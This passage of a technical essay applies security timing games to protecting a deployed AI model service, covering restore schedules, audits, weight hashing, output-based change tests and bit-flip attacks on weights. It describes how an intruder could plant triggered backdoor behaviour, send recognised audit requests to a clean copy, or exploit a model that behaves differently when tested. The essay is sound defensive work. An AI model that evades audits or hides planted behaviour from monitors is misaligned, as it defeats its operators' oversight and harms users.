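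They took the attacker's cost from the underground market, where the security company Symantec had reported prices of $4 to $30 for a stolen e-mail password in 2008. They set the defender's cost at $17, roughly what a large beverage company spent on each help-desk call about a password reset, according to a 2004 case study by the research firm Gartner. They assumed that a day of control was worth $2 to either side, so a reset costs as much as 8.5 days of control are worth, and a theft as much as 2 to 15 days. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative.

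With a fixed 90-day reset, the thief steals each new password as soon as the owner sets it. The owner's share of control is therefore zero, and their benefit is −8.5/90, or about −0.09. A schedule with exponentially distributed random intervals, set at the best rate, always gives the owner a positive benefit.

| Cost of a theft | Average time between resets | Owner's benefit per day | Thief's benefit per day |
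|---|---|---|---|
| $4 (2 days) | 289 days | $0.06 | $1.77 |
| $10 (5 days) | 116 days | $0.14 | $1.46 |
| $18 (9 days) | 66 days | $0.27 | $1.05 |
| $20 (10 days) | 10 days | $0.30 | 0 |
| $30 (15 days) | 15 days | $0.87 | 0 |

The jump from 66 days to 10 occurs at the 0.854 threshold, which here corresponds to a theft cost of just under 10 days. Below that cost, the owner mostly tolerates the thief.

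The better schedules are random, but they also have a different average interval. Theorem 7 can be used to separate the two effects. If the owner kept the 90-day average and only made the intervals exponential, the owner would control the account about 11% of the time against the $4 thief and 29% against the $30 thief. Against the $30 thief, randomness alone raises the owner's benefit from −$0.19 a day to about $0.39. Changing the password six times as often raises it the rest of the way to $0.87, and a fixed reset every 14 days would give nearly the same benefit.

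### Slow attacks on a visible defender

Laszka and colleagues changed the game in three ways. Their attacker learns of every restore immediately, with nothing deducted from its payoff. An attack takes a random time to succeed, and fails if the defender moves before it finishes. The defender also faces many untargeted attackers, such as people recruiting computers into a botnet, who attack at random regardless of what the defender does. *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, a companion paper by the same three researchers, gives the same advice for a targeted attacker alone. The untargeted attackers therefore aren't responsible for the new conclusion, and the calculations below leave them out.

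Suppose the attacker starts again immediately after each restore, and let F(s) be the probability that an attack succeeds within s days. In an interval of l days, the attacker can expect to hold the resource for the integral of F from 0 to l. The defender's average loss per day, including the cost of moving, is then

L(l) = (1/l) × (k0 + ∫ F(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to l.

Each restore returns both players to the same starting position, so if one interval length minimises the defender's loss, the defender has no reason to use another. Laszka and colleagues prove that at most one such length exists, and that if none does, the defender should not move at all. Against a fixed interval, the attacker should attack either immediately after each restore or not at all, since waiting only shortens the time in control.

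To put numbers on this, suppose attack times are exponential with an average of 5 days and the operator restores every 3 days. The companion paper's formula gives the attacker's share as

1 − (1 − e^(−3/5))/(3/5) ≈ 0.25.

An intruder who could return instantly would hold the service almost all the time. If the operator kept the 3-day average but drew the intervals from an exponential distribution, the slow attacker's share of the time would rise to 37.5%, because the long gaps would let it finish an attack and hold the service until the operator's next move.

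Zhang and colleagues found the same pair of strategies in their game with several machines and limited budgets. Their attacker either strikes straight after a restore or skips the whole interval. They also show that if the length of one interval helps to predict the next, the attacker can save its budget for the intervals that are likely to be long.

Laszka and colleagues say that their result contradicts the lesson of FlipIt. The results differ because in the 2012 game, the attacker can find out whether it has lost control only by making another takeover move, and random timing makes it waste some of those moves. An attacker who can see restores without making a move doesn't need to predict them.

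The delayed exponential schedule, with an average of 17.9 days between restores, drives out an attacker who has to give up 10 days' worth of control for every look. But if the same attacker can see restores for free, it can take over straight after each one and hold the service all the time, gaining an average of 17.9 days of control for every 10 it gives up.

If the attacker can see the defender's moves without effort and take over instantly, only moving often enough protects the defender, however the moves are spaced. Irregular spacing can make matters worse, because the attacker can wait to see whether a gap will be long before committing resources to a takeover. Slow attacks give even spacing its advantage, because each restore then guarantees the defender some time in control, and equal intervals make the best use of that time.

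### Secret dates and public rates

Bowers and colleagues advise defenders to limit what the attacker can learn, for instance by keeping no log of when they cleaned a system, while Laszka and colleagues advise a public commitment. These recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because in both games the attacker ends up knowing the defender's rate. Theorem 8 assumes that an observing attacker has worked out this rate and will make the best reply. The recommendations still differ on whether to hide the dates of restores, which helps only if the attacker has no other way to see them.

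Announcing a schedule can also give a stable outcome to a game that otherwise has none. In the running example, attacks take 5 days on average. If the attacker always started again at once, the operator would do best to restore about every 2.7 days. At that pace, an attack would gain about 0.6 days of control but use resources worth 10 days, so the attacker would give up. The operator would then stop restoring, and the attacker would return.

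The operator escapes this cycle by committing to an interval just under 14.7 days. An attack started right after a restore then gains slightly less than 10 days on average, so it isn't worthwhile, and the operator's benefit is about 0.966. With instant attacks the interval had to be under 10 days, so the attacker's slowness lets the operator wait nearly five days longer between restores.

Committing to an announced schedule can also determine whether defence is worthwhile. In one of Laszka and colleagues' numerical examples, the attacker's move cost, its gain per day and the average attack time all equal 1. A defender that announces no schedule gives up once its own move cost passes 1.09, while one that announces a schedule can keep deterring the attacker until that cost reaches 1.93.

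Their analysis of announcements covers only fixed schedules and never moving. However, a random schedule could not deter this attacker with fewer restores. For the same average interval, an attacker who always strikes immediately gains at least as much from uneven gaps as from even ones, because an attack is most likely to have already succeeded by the extra days of a long gap. Whether some announced random schedule would suit a defender who tolerates a few attacks remains an open question.

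### Can the intruder tell?

No one has published measurements of how quickly intruders notice a restore of an AI service or how soon they get back in. How quickly they notice probably depends on what they hold.

An intruder running code on a serving machine knows after a restart that it has to get back in, though it may not know whether the restart was routine or a security measure. An intruder who has altered the weights and has no other access can check for a restore by sending the service a request that used to produce the altered behaviour. If the operator restores the copies in a large fleet in turn, the intruder may need several requests, since different copies answer them. For stolen keys, Zhang and colleagues assume that detecting an expired key takes almost no effort compared with stealing a new one.

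In all of these cases, looking costs the attacker much less than a takeover. This is closer to Laszka and colleagues' game, where the attacker sees the defender's moves for free, than to the 2012 game, where looking has a cost. Merlevede and colleagues report that later versions of FlipIt often make the defender's moves completely visible, and this seems the safer assumption for a model service.

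The operator can make it riskier for an attacker to check whether the defender has moved. Bowers and colleagues sketch a version of the password game in which every check adds to the attacker's risk of detection, because the system logs failed logins and someone may investigate them. An operator could similarly monitor for attempts to use retired keys, or for repeated requests that resemble tests of a planted behaviour.

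*A Game-Theoretic Framework for the Virtual Machines Migration Timing Problem* (Anwar, Atia and Guirguis, 2018) models a less informed attacker. In the model, a cloud company moves customers' virtual machines between physical computers to get them away from malicious neighbours. The attacker does not fully observe the company's strategy and can only choose how fast to launch new machines in the hope of landing beside the victim. The paper also cites research in which adversaries could sometimes track the machines that had moved, and a proposal for moving them less visibly. An operator who relies on hidden restores would need to test whether attackers can detect them.

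### Minutes or weeks to get back in

How soon an intruder returns depends mainly on whether the restore closed the way in. If the clean copy has the same software flaw as the old one, or the stolen key still works, the intruder can repeat the same steps, perhaps within minutes. In that case, the time the first break-in took is a poor guide to how long the second will take.

Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra (2016), in *When to Reset Your Keys*, suggest interpreting the attack time as the time an attacker needs to discover a new vulnerability. That could well take weeks, but the interpretation fits only if the defender has removed the old vulnerability. Laszka and colleagues likewise assume that all attack times come from the same distribution, however often the attacker has already succeeded.

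An attacker who can return quickly can probably also return with little effort, which weakens deterrence. Suppose the first takeover in the running example takes effort worth 10 days of control, but each repeat takes effort worth only 0.1 days. To make repeats unprofitable, the operator would have to restore more than ten times a day. Each restore takes effort worth half a day of control, so the operator would spend more than five days' worth every day. No schedule can solve this problem, so the operator has to close the attacker's way in.

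A defender can keep re-entry slow by changing what the intruder finds after each move. Li and Zheng (2019), in *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, study a defender who switches between system configurations, such as different operating system versions or network layouts. The attacker sees each switch immediately but must guess the new configuration, and a wrong guess wastes the whole period until the next switch. If the defender chooses between two equally attractive configurations by coin toss, the attacker's expected time in control is half what it would be if the attacker knew which one was running.

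Li and Zheng choose the configuration at random but keep the timing predictable, with a set period that depends on the configuration the defender is leaving. An operator could do something similar with servers that run different software, provided that the same flaw doesn't let an attacker into all of them.

The table gives the schedule that each pair of answers favours.

| What the intruder can see | Return takes minutes | Return takes weeks |
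|---|---|---|
| Sees each restore at little or no cost | Spacing gives no protection. Restore often enough to make every takeover a loss, or close the way in | Fixed intervals, announced |
| Has to retake the service to find out | Random intervals with a minimum wait, and secret dates | Probably random intervals, though no theorem covers this case |

An operator who wants to learn the attack times instead of guessing them could use the method of Zheng and colleagues. At each restore, their defender finds out whether an attack succeeded and, if so, how long it took, then adjusts the interval. The operator learns the most from long intervals. If an attack takes four days, an operator who restores after ten days can calculate what any shorter interval would have lost, but one who restores after three learns only that the attack takes longer than three days.

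The method relies on frequent break-ins. Zheng and colleagues have in mind companies such as Facebook, which can pool data from thousands of similar attacks on users' accounts. The operator of a single model will have few break-ins to study, and will learn nothing from them unless it examines the old copy before overwriting it.

An operator who can't answer either question risks two mistakes of different sizes. Random intervals raise the share of a slow intruder that sees everything from 25% to 37.5% in the example with 3-day restores, while fixed intervals can give permanent control of the service to a fast intruder that has to spend resources to look. Because intruders on a model service can probably look using few resources, the smaller mistake is also the more likely one. If restores take as little control time as in the running example, the operator can largely avoid the choice by restoring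 more often than every 10 days. Either schedule then deters an attacker that really does give up the equivalent of 10 days of control for each takeover.

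## Auditing first and restoring only when something is found

An operator who restores often enough to deter attackers will mostly replace copies that no attacker has altered. In the running example, with a restore every 20 days and a takeover every 400, nineteen restores in twenty overwrite a clean model. Auditing first would avoid most of these unnecessary restores.

Pham and Cid (2012), in *Are We Compromised?*, added this option to the game. A player can check who is in control, at a separate fixed cost, and then move only if the opponent has taken over. They argue that security assessments usually test whether a system is vulnerable, which it certainly is against a persistent attacker, so organisations should also check whether someone has already broken in. The defender's cost per audit is u0, measured in days of control like k0.

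### What the defender gains by looking first

Take a defender who audits at equal intervals from a random starting point and restores immediately whenever an audit finds a takeover. After every audit the defender is in control, exactly as after a blind restore, so the players' shares of the time are the same as in the periodic game. Only the defender's costs change. Every audit costs u0, but the defender pays k0 only when there is an intruder to remove. If the defender audits at least as often as the attacker moves, that happens once per attack, so

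β0 = 1 − α1/(2α0) − u0α0 − k0α1.

If the attacker is faster, every audit finds a takeover, and β0 = α0/(2α1) − (u0 + k0)α0.

The best audit rate against a slower attacker is √(α1/(2u0)), which is the earlier formula for restores with u0 in place of k0. At that rate, the defender loses √(2u0α1), split equally between takeovers and audits, plus k0α1 for removing intruders. A defender who restores at the best rate without auditing first loses √(2k0α1).

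In the running example, suppose each audit uses up 0.05 days of control and the attacker strikes once every 400 days. With blind restores every 20 days, the operator loses 5% of the time. With audits, the best interval is 6.3 days. The attacker then has control 0.8% of the time, audits use up another 0.8% and the occasional restore uses up 0.1%, for a total loss of about 1.7%.

Comparing the two losses shows that audits win as long as

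α1 < 2(√k0 − √u0)²/k0².

A blind defender stops restoring once the attack rate passes 1/(2k0). When u0 is a quarter of k0, the two limits are equal. So an audit that costs at most a quarter as much as a restore is better at every attack rate where blind restores are worthwhile. If an audit costs as much as a restore, the defender should skip it, because restoring straight away achieves the same result for less.

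When an audit's cost falls between those two values, the attack rate determines whether auditing first is better than restoring blindly. In the running example, an audit costing 0.3 days would still beat blind restores unless attacks came more often than about once every five days. With attacks that frequent, an audit would mostly confirm a compromise the defender could have assumed.

### Deterrence when either side can check

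One attack every 400 days was the attacker's equilibrium response to blind restores, and a rational attacker would respond differently to audits. If every audit is accurate, audits just under 20 days apart are enough to make a blind attacker's takeovers unprofitable. The operator gives up 0.25% of its time in control to these audits, compared with 2.5% for restores at the same interval.

Attackers can check too, and Pham and Cid give their checks a separate cost, u1. An attacker who moves only after losing control wastes no moves, so the defender may have to act more often to drive it out. The required rate is the larger of 1/(2k1) and

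(k1 + u1 − √(u1(2k1 + u1)))/k1².

If the attacker's checks are free, the formula gives 1/k1, the same limit as for an observing attacker, so the operator in the example has to audit or restore more than once every 10 days. If each check costs the attacker 0.1 days, the limit is about once every 11.5 days.

When both sides check before moving, no pair of fixed rates is stable. Once a player checks faster than its opponent moves, checking even faster doesn't make it move more often, so each player has a reason to check faster than the other. Pham and Cid conclude that the defender must keep tracking how often attacks occur and adjust. An operator who has never found an attack would struggle to follow that advice, but can avoid the problem by committing to a rate that drives the attacker out.

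An operator who finds a takeover may also learn how it happened. Pham and Cid model a defender who spends extra on strengthening the system each time it regains control. If that spending raises the attacker's cost in proportion, the defender should spend enough after the first takeover to make a second one unprofitable. If the returns diminish, the attacker may give up only after several takeovers.

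### Audits that miss a takeover

Pham and Cid then give each audit a probability p of noticing a takeover. They assume that audits never raise false alarms, and that once an audit has missed a takeover, later audits miss it too until the attacker next touches the resource. The benefit becomes

β0 = p(1 − α1/(2α0)) − u0α0 − pk0α1

when the defender is the faster player. With p = 0.9 in the running example, one takeover in ten lasts the full 400 days until the attacker's next move, which loses the operator 10% of the time before anything else. Even at the best interval of 6.7 days, the total loss is about 11.6%, more than twice the loss from blind restores.

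At this attack rate, an audit would have to catch about 97% of takeovers to do as well as blind restores. An audit that catches 90% is better only if attacks come more often than about once every 40 days, since each new action by the attacker gives the defender another chance to notice it.

Spending more on each audit may not close the gap. Pham and Cid suggest that an audit with cost u0 catches a takeover with probability p = 1 − 1/(vu0 + 1), where 1/v is the cost of an audit that catches half of all takeovers. If an audit costing 0.05 days catches 90%, then v is 180. With that v, the operator's lowest possible loss from auditing alone is about 5.8%, with audits that cost 0.28 days each.

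Such audits also won't deter a patient attacker. If audits that catch 90% of takeovers run every 6.7 days, an attacker who strikes every 400 days holds the service for an average of 43 days per takeover, in return for effort worth 10 days of control. Nearly all of that time comes from the one takeover in ten that the audits miss.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that an audit that misses a takeover once will keep missing it. If every audit had a fresh 90% chance of catching the intruder, the next audit would probably catch a takeover that the last one missed, and the operator's loss would be only about 1.9%. An operator therefore needs to know why an audit fails. An audit that fails because of an unlucky sample may succeed next time, but one that never examines the part the intruder altered will fail every time.

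Records of past intrusions suggest that repeated misses may be common. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) found exact discovery times for 150 publicly reported hacking and malware incidents. Discovery took 198 days on average, but victims discovered 23% of the attacks within 20 days. If the daily chance of discovery were constant, the same average would imply about 10%. The pattern fits a mixture of intrusions that victims notice quickly and others that they overlook repeatedly. The evidence is weak because the 150 cases were drawn from 1,795 relevant incidents, and the data exclude intrusions that nobody ever discovered.

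### Frequent audits and occasional restores

An operator can limit the damage from repeated misses by also restoring at long intervals, whatever the audits find. Pham and Cid compare auditing with blind restoring but do not analyse the two together, so the following calculation is an untested extension of their model.

Let the operator audit every a days and restore unconditionally every R days, where R is a multiple of a. An audit that works ends a takeover after a/2 days on average. If the audits miss it, the next unconditional restore ends it after R/2 days on average. The operator's total loss is

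u0/a + k0/R + α1(p·a/2 + (1 − p)·R/2 + p·k0).

The best audit interval is a = √(2u0/(pα1)), and the best restore interval is R = √(2k0/((1 − p)α1)). For the running example with p = 0.9, that means an audit about every 6.7 days and a restore about every 63 days.

| Schedule | Time lost to the attacker | Cost of audits and restores | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore every 20 days | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
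| Perfect audit every 6.3 days | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 90% audit every 6.7 days | 10.8% | 0.9% | 11.6% |
| 90% audit every 7 days, restore every 63 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

The combined schedule also deters a blind attacker, whose takeovers would last 6.3 days on average. An attacker who sees the restores could attack right after one and hold the service for an average of 12.6 days. Audits every 5 days with restores every 50 days would reduce that to 9.5 days, which is less than the effort of a takeover. The operator would give up 2%, compared with 5% to drive out the same attacker with blind restores alone.

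False alarms limit how often it makes sense to audit. If a fraction f of audits raise a false alarm and each one leads to a restore, an audit effectively costs u0 + f·k0. At f = 1% this adds only 0.005 days per audit in the example, but an hourly test with that rate would trigger an unnecessary restore about every four days. (Such restores are not entirely wasted, since they also end any takeover that earlier audits missed.)

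### Checking the files and the machines

How close a real audit comes to p = 0.9 depends on what the intruder changed. For stored weights, the most exact method is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, publishes a signing format that lists the hashes of all a model's files and protects the list with one signature. It also advises checking the signature each time the model is used. Based on Spoczynski and Melara's figures, computing the hash probably takes less time than the 72 minutes of control deducted for an audit in the running example.

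A matching hash shows only that the file is the one somebody signed. If the weights were already malicious when they were signed, the hash will match at every audit. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats a claim about a model's integrity as separate from claims about how it was made or what properties it has.

The operator also needs to know the right hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studied quantized models, which store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. Developers usually sign the original weights, while users run a quantized version made by someone else. None of the 198 repositories studied, which were among the most downloaded for such models on the sharing site Hugging Face, recorded enough information for an outsider to reproduce the file bit for bit. An operator who makes the quantized file and records its hash avoids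 this problem.

Without an exact match, the auditor has to tell tampering from harmless differences between two honest conversions. In one model with 1.1 billion parameters of the type tested, about two million small, evenly scattered edits could go undetected among those differences. Liu and Tsai also made a targeted edit to the parameters for a single word, which changed the model's next word on two of three test prompts. None of their three statistical measures detected the edit, though an exact hash comparison would have.

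Checking only part of a file saves time but often misses small edits. If an auditor checks a random tenth of the blocks, the chance of finding an edit is 10% if it is confined to one block and about 88% if it is spread over 20. A fixed sample would never catch an edit outside it, but drawing a new sample for each audit makes the misses independent, so finding even a one-block edit takes ten audits on average.

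Hashing the stored file does not check the copies in accelerator memory or the software that serves them. Hardware attestation covers some of this gap. A protected part of the processor signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, and the operator compares it with the expected values. This verifies only what was measured, as of the time of measurement. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SILK* that trusted hardware can authenticate a model when it loads without guaranteeing that the weights stay intact during use.

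Their remedy builds small secret-keyed checks into the quantized weights, and a guard circuit verifies them whenever the accelerator reads from memory. In a hardware test with a model of half a billion parameters, reading all the weights took 0.41% longer. If lost running time counts as lost control, that is about half the loss from audits in the running example, and the check is continuous. But it requires a new circuit, and Qi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and malicious models authorised by the operator.

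Designs that embed checks in the weights can have fixed blind spots. *SANAI* (2026) tested two such designs by injecting 70,192 single-bit flips into each. One design caught every flip in a weight's second-highest bit but only half of those in the bit below it, and it also had a blind spot at the highest bit, which sets the sign. Its developers chose the other design as their main one. Neither design raised a false alarm on 100 test images. An attacker who knew about such a blind spot could use it every time, and the audit would then miss repeatedly, which is what makes auditing alone do badly in Pham and Cid's model.

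*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes a defence that audits individual cache blocks and restores only those that fail. The cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already read, so that several requests can share them. The defence stores a hash of each block and checks the block against it whenever a request reuses the block. If the hashes differ, the system discards the block and recomputes it from the model's weights. Restoring a block takes one pass through the model, so even auditing at every use can be worthwhile.

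### Testing the model's answers

An auditor can also test a service by examining its outputs. Most of these tests were developed for customers who suspect a provider of secretly switching to a cheaper model, but an operator can run them on its own service. Researchers usually report a test's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher suspicion score than an unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. An AUC can't be used as p in Pham and Cid's model, because the chance of detection also depends on how many false alarms the auditor will accept.

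In the most thorough test, the auditor replays answers on a trusted copy of the model. A model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reuses the random seed from the original run. If nothing has changed, more than 98% of the tokens match, and the rest usually differ for harmless numerical reasons. The auditor scores how far each mismatch departs from the trusted copy's choice and averages the scores over many tokens.

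The method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to reliably detect compression of the model's cache alone. For one of the three models, the standard score could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the answers at a false-alarm rate of 1% when the auditor had to allow for different accelerators. Some cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a trusted replay, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with seven billion parameters.

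Two cheaper tests check for any change since an earlier date. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its answer. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) need only the text of the answer. They search for prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

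*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the harder case in which only some of the answers come from a different model. The auditor scores each answer by how unlikely a trusted copy would be to produce it, adjusts for harmless differences in settings, and counts the answers that remain very unlikely. An operator would face a similar problem if an intruder had altered one in ten copies in a fleet.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
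|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Trusted copy and random seeds | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantization | Results reported at 1% | One replay of about 300 tokens |
| Chauvin and colleagues, token probabilities | First-token probabilities | Average AUC 0.915 | Depends on the chosen threshold | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Chauvin and colleagues, text only | Text of the answers | Average AUC 0.9 | Depends on the chosen threshold | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
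| *API-TAIL* | Trusted copy and text of the answers | 33% to 100% of audits for the main substitutes, at 10% of traffic | At most 6.9% | Under $0.16 and two to eight minutes of accelerator time per audit |

The averages hide some changes that a test hardly ever catches. *API-TAIL* detected at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings. But when an older version of the same model came from its developer's own platform, with ordinary user settings, the test never caught it at 10% of traffic and caught it only 7% of the time at 25%. Repeating the audit would barely help there, but in the setting with 33% detection, repeating it with fresh requests should expose the substitute after about three audits on average.

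Tests that detect any change also detect harmless ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, which could equally have come from new software, new hardware or new weights. The later text-only test found changes in eight of 53 services over 23 days. An operator knows when it has updated its own system, so it can discount alarms caused by those updates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend running their inexpensive test often and investigating more closely when it detects a change. This suits a service where a restore costs much more than a second audit.

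These tests cost far less than half a day of control is worth. Making audits cheaper would help little, since even free audits that catch 90% of takeovers would lose the operator about 10% if later audits keep missing the same takeovers. None of these tests can detect an intruder who leaves the model's answers unchanged. For example, someone who controls the serving software can copy users' conversations without changing a token, and only an audit of the machines could reveal it.

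### Looking for planted behaviour

An intruder may also plant a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary requests will probably never contain the trigger, so an auditor who watches for the behaviour may never see it. Checking whether the model has been changed is more promising. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) usually shifts all of a model's parameters a little, which affects its answers to many other prompts. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87, using prompts unrelated to the training examples.

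Smaller edits are harder to detect. In the 2025 tests, all the methods struggled to detect changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. One LoRA step moved a small model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. None of these studies measured detection of a behaviour that an intruder had deliberately hidden, so their detection rates should not be used as p against such an attacker. A hash comparison would still catch any such edit to the stored file, unless the behaviour was already in the reference copy.

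In that case, the operator can only test how the model behaves, and the model may detect the test and behave differently during it.

### Keeping the intruder from recognising an audit

An intruder who can recognise audit requests can send them to a clean copy of the model and let the altered copies answer everyone else. Every audit would then miss the alteration, however accurate the test. Bowers and colleagues described this problem in 2012 for companies that audit their cloud providers, since a provider receives every request and so sees every audit. They recommended making spot checks unpredictable and audit requests indistinguishable from normal ones, so that the customer can spread audits slowly through its ordinary traffic. They left the design of such requests to future work.

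*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that dishonest providers might detect and evade benchmark questions, or randomly mix answers from the right model and the wrong one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires prompts that look like ordinary traffic. But a weak test can fail even when it is concealed. *API-TAIL*, which draws many of its prompts from real conversations, found that the rank-based test never caught a 10% substitution once it had to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

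The cheapest tests are among the easiest to recognise. Few real users send the letter "x" and ask for a one-token reply, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could answer such requests differently. These tests can also stop working for other reasons. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there.

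An operator can check a random sample of real conversations by replaying them after the service has answered, which an outside customer may not be able to do. The intruder then has to answer every request before anyone has decided which to check. The operator needs a log of requests, answers and random seeds that the intruder can't alter, and permission to use customers' conversations for these checks.

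Audits of files and memory also need unpredictable dates. An intruder who knows when the next hash check is due could put the original file back for the check and reinstall the altered one afterwards. Random timing prevents this but makes the average takeover last longer. With exponential intervals and perfect audits, the operator in the running example would do best to audit every 4.5 days on average, and its total loss would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%. Bowers and colleagues would also have the auditor change the timing of the next checks after finding a violation.

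## When restoring the weights returns control and when it does not

Finding an intruder helps only if the restore that follows removes the intruder. Every move in FlipIt succeeds, so a restore always does this in the game. In a deployed model, success depends on where the attacker made the change and whether the restore replaces that part with a clean version.

| What is wrong | Effect of reloading the weights from the reference copy | What else the operator needs |
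|---|---|---|
| Weights corrupted in memory | Returns control | Protection against repeated corruption |
| Weight file altered in storage | Returns control only if the reference copy is a separate, clean file | A copy the intruder can't reach, and a record of its hash |
| Serving software compromised, weights intact | None | Rebuilt machines |
| Planted behaviour in the reference copy | Reinstalls the planted behaviour | An older copy or a newly trained model |
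| The model's own learned behaviour | Brings back the same model | A different model, or tighter limits on this one |

### Independent and shared failures

Suppose each restore works with probability q, independently of the others, and the operator can't tell whether it worked. A takeover at a random moment lasts δ/2 days on average until the first restore. On average, (1 − q)/q restores fail before one works, and each failure gives the attacker another δ days. The attacker's expected time in control is therefore

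δ/2 + δ(1 − q)/q.

At q = 0.5, the average takeover lasts 1.5δ, three times as long as when restores always work. If an operator restores every 20 days, the average rises from 10 days to 30.

More frequent restores can make up for this. A blind attacker loses on every takeover if δ is below 2k1q/(2 − q). An observing attacker, who attacks right after a restore, expects δ/q days of control and loses if δ is below qk1. The table applies both limits to the running example.

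| Chance that a restore works | Longest interval that deters a blind attacker | Share of time spent on restores | Longest interval that deters an observing attacker | Share of time spent on restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 days | 2.5% | 10 days | 5% |
| 90% | 16.4 days | 3.1% | 9 days | 5.6% |
| 50% | 6.7 days | 7.5% | 5 days | 10% |
| 10% | 1.1 days | 47.5% | 1 day | 50% |

These limits apply only if each restore succeeds or fails independently of earlier ones. That might be the case if restores fail because a machine happened to be offline during the update. Repeating a restore does not help if the same fault makes every attempt fail.

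Suppose that one takeover in ten reaches a part of the system that restores never replace, and that such a takeover lasts 200 days, about the average time that victims of recorded breaches took to discover them. With restores every 20 days, the average takeover lasts 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29 days. Daily restores would shorten it to about 20.5 days, and no schedule could bring it below 20. An attacker who needs an average of 10 days of control per takeover to break even would therefore profit however often the operator restored the weights.

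### Weights corrupted while the model runs

Restores work best against corruption in accelerator memory, because the stored file is still good. Memory bits can flip by accident, or attackers can flip them deliberately. The best-studied attack is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses memory so rapidly that it disturbs neighbouring cells.

Flipping a few bits in a model's weights can ruin it. In the worst of 50 trials, *GPUHammer* (2025) cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.5% with a single bit flip. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack that cut the accuracy of a language model with eight billion parameters from 67.3% to zero with three flips. *SBFA* (2025) describes a way to break a language model with a single well-chosen flip, although an earlier study had found language models fairly tolerant of such faults.

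An operator would soon notice a model that gets everything wrong, but subtler damage is also possible. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* cites an attack that planted a hidden behaviour in a neural network by flipping one bit. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found that faults introduced during loading persisted until the next reload, while the stored file stayed intact. They recommend periodically hashing the weights in memory.

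Reloading a large model takes time, so *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) repairs only the damaged parameters. It feeds the model a fixed test input and compares an internal result with one recorded at deployment. With a 200-token test input, it detected between 91% and 99.8% of single random bit flips, depending on the model. Running the test with every request added between 1% and 7.7% to the running time. Most of the flips it missed were in the least significant bits and did not meaningfully change the model's predictions.

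The repair recovers the exact original values of up to 50 parameters per layer, using extra memory equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's own. It was more than 100 times faster than a full reload, and it detected and repaired every bit flip from two published attacks on one model. However, an attacker who knew the test input might look for changes that don't affect its result, so the operator should keep that input secret.

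A repaired model may work again but still differ from the original. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters repaired a damaged copy in which random values had replaced 139,264 weights. None of the repaired weights matched its original value, and the repaired rows resembled the originals no more closely than the random values had. The repair mainly shrank the damaging values. An operator who accepted such a repair would have a new model with a new hash, and would need to test it as one.

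Reloading also doesn't stop the attacker from corrupting the memory again. NVIDIA, which makes the accelerators in these studies, recommends error-correcting memory as the main defence against Rowhammer. This memory repairs single flips and detects double ones. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced 387 double flips and two triple flips across four types of NVIDIA card. On a card with error correction switched on, their attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour.

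Each such error makes the card unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. At those rates, the card would be out of service a quarter of the time, even if the attacker never controlled the model. The attacker in effect decides when the defender has to move. Nine uncorrectable errors in one memory bank are also enough to qualify the card for replacement as defective, and reloading the weights can't fix that.

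These attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same card, and the researchers demonstrated them on workstation cards. Lin, Yan and colleagues wrote in *GPUBreach* (2026) that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on the stacked memory of server-class cards. An operator that uses such cards and runs no outsiders' programs on them is therefore less exposed.

### Altered files and the reference copy

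If an intruder has altered the weight file that an operator restores from, restoring more often spreads the attacker's version faster. A test such as LM-Fix's wouldn't detect the alteration if the operator had recorded the test's reference result from the altered weights.

To regain control, the operator needs a reference copy that the intruder couldn't reach. The operator can prepare one as follows:

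1. Hash every file in the release as soon as it is final, including the settings and small programs that accompany the weights, and sign the list of hashes.
2. Keep the signing key away from the machines that store and serve the model. An intruder who can sign files can make an altered model pass every check.
3. Keep at least one copy offline, or in storage that nobody can overwrite, along with the signed list.
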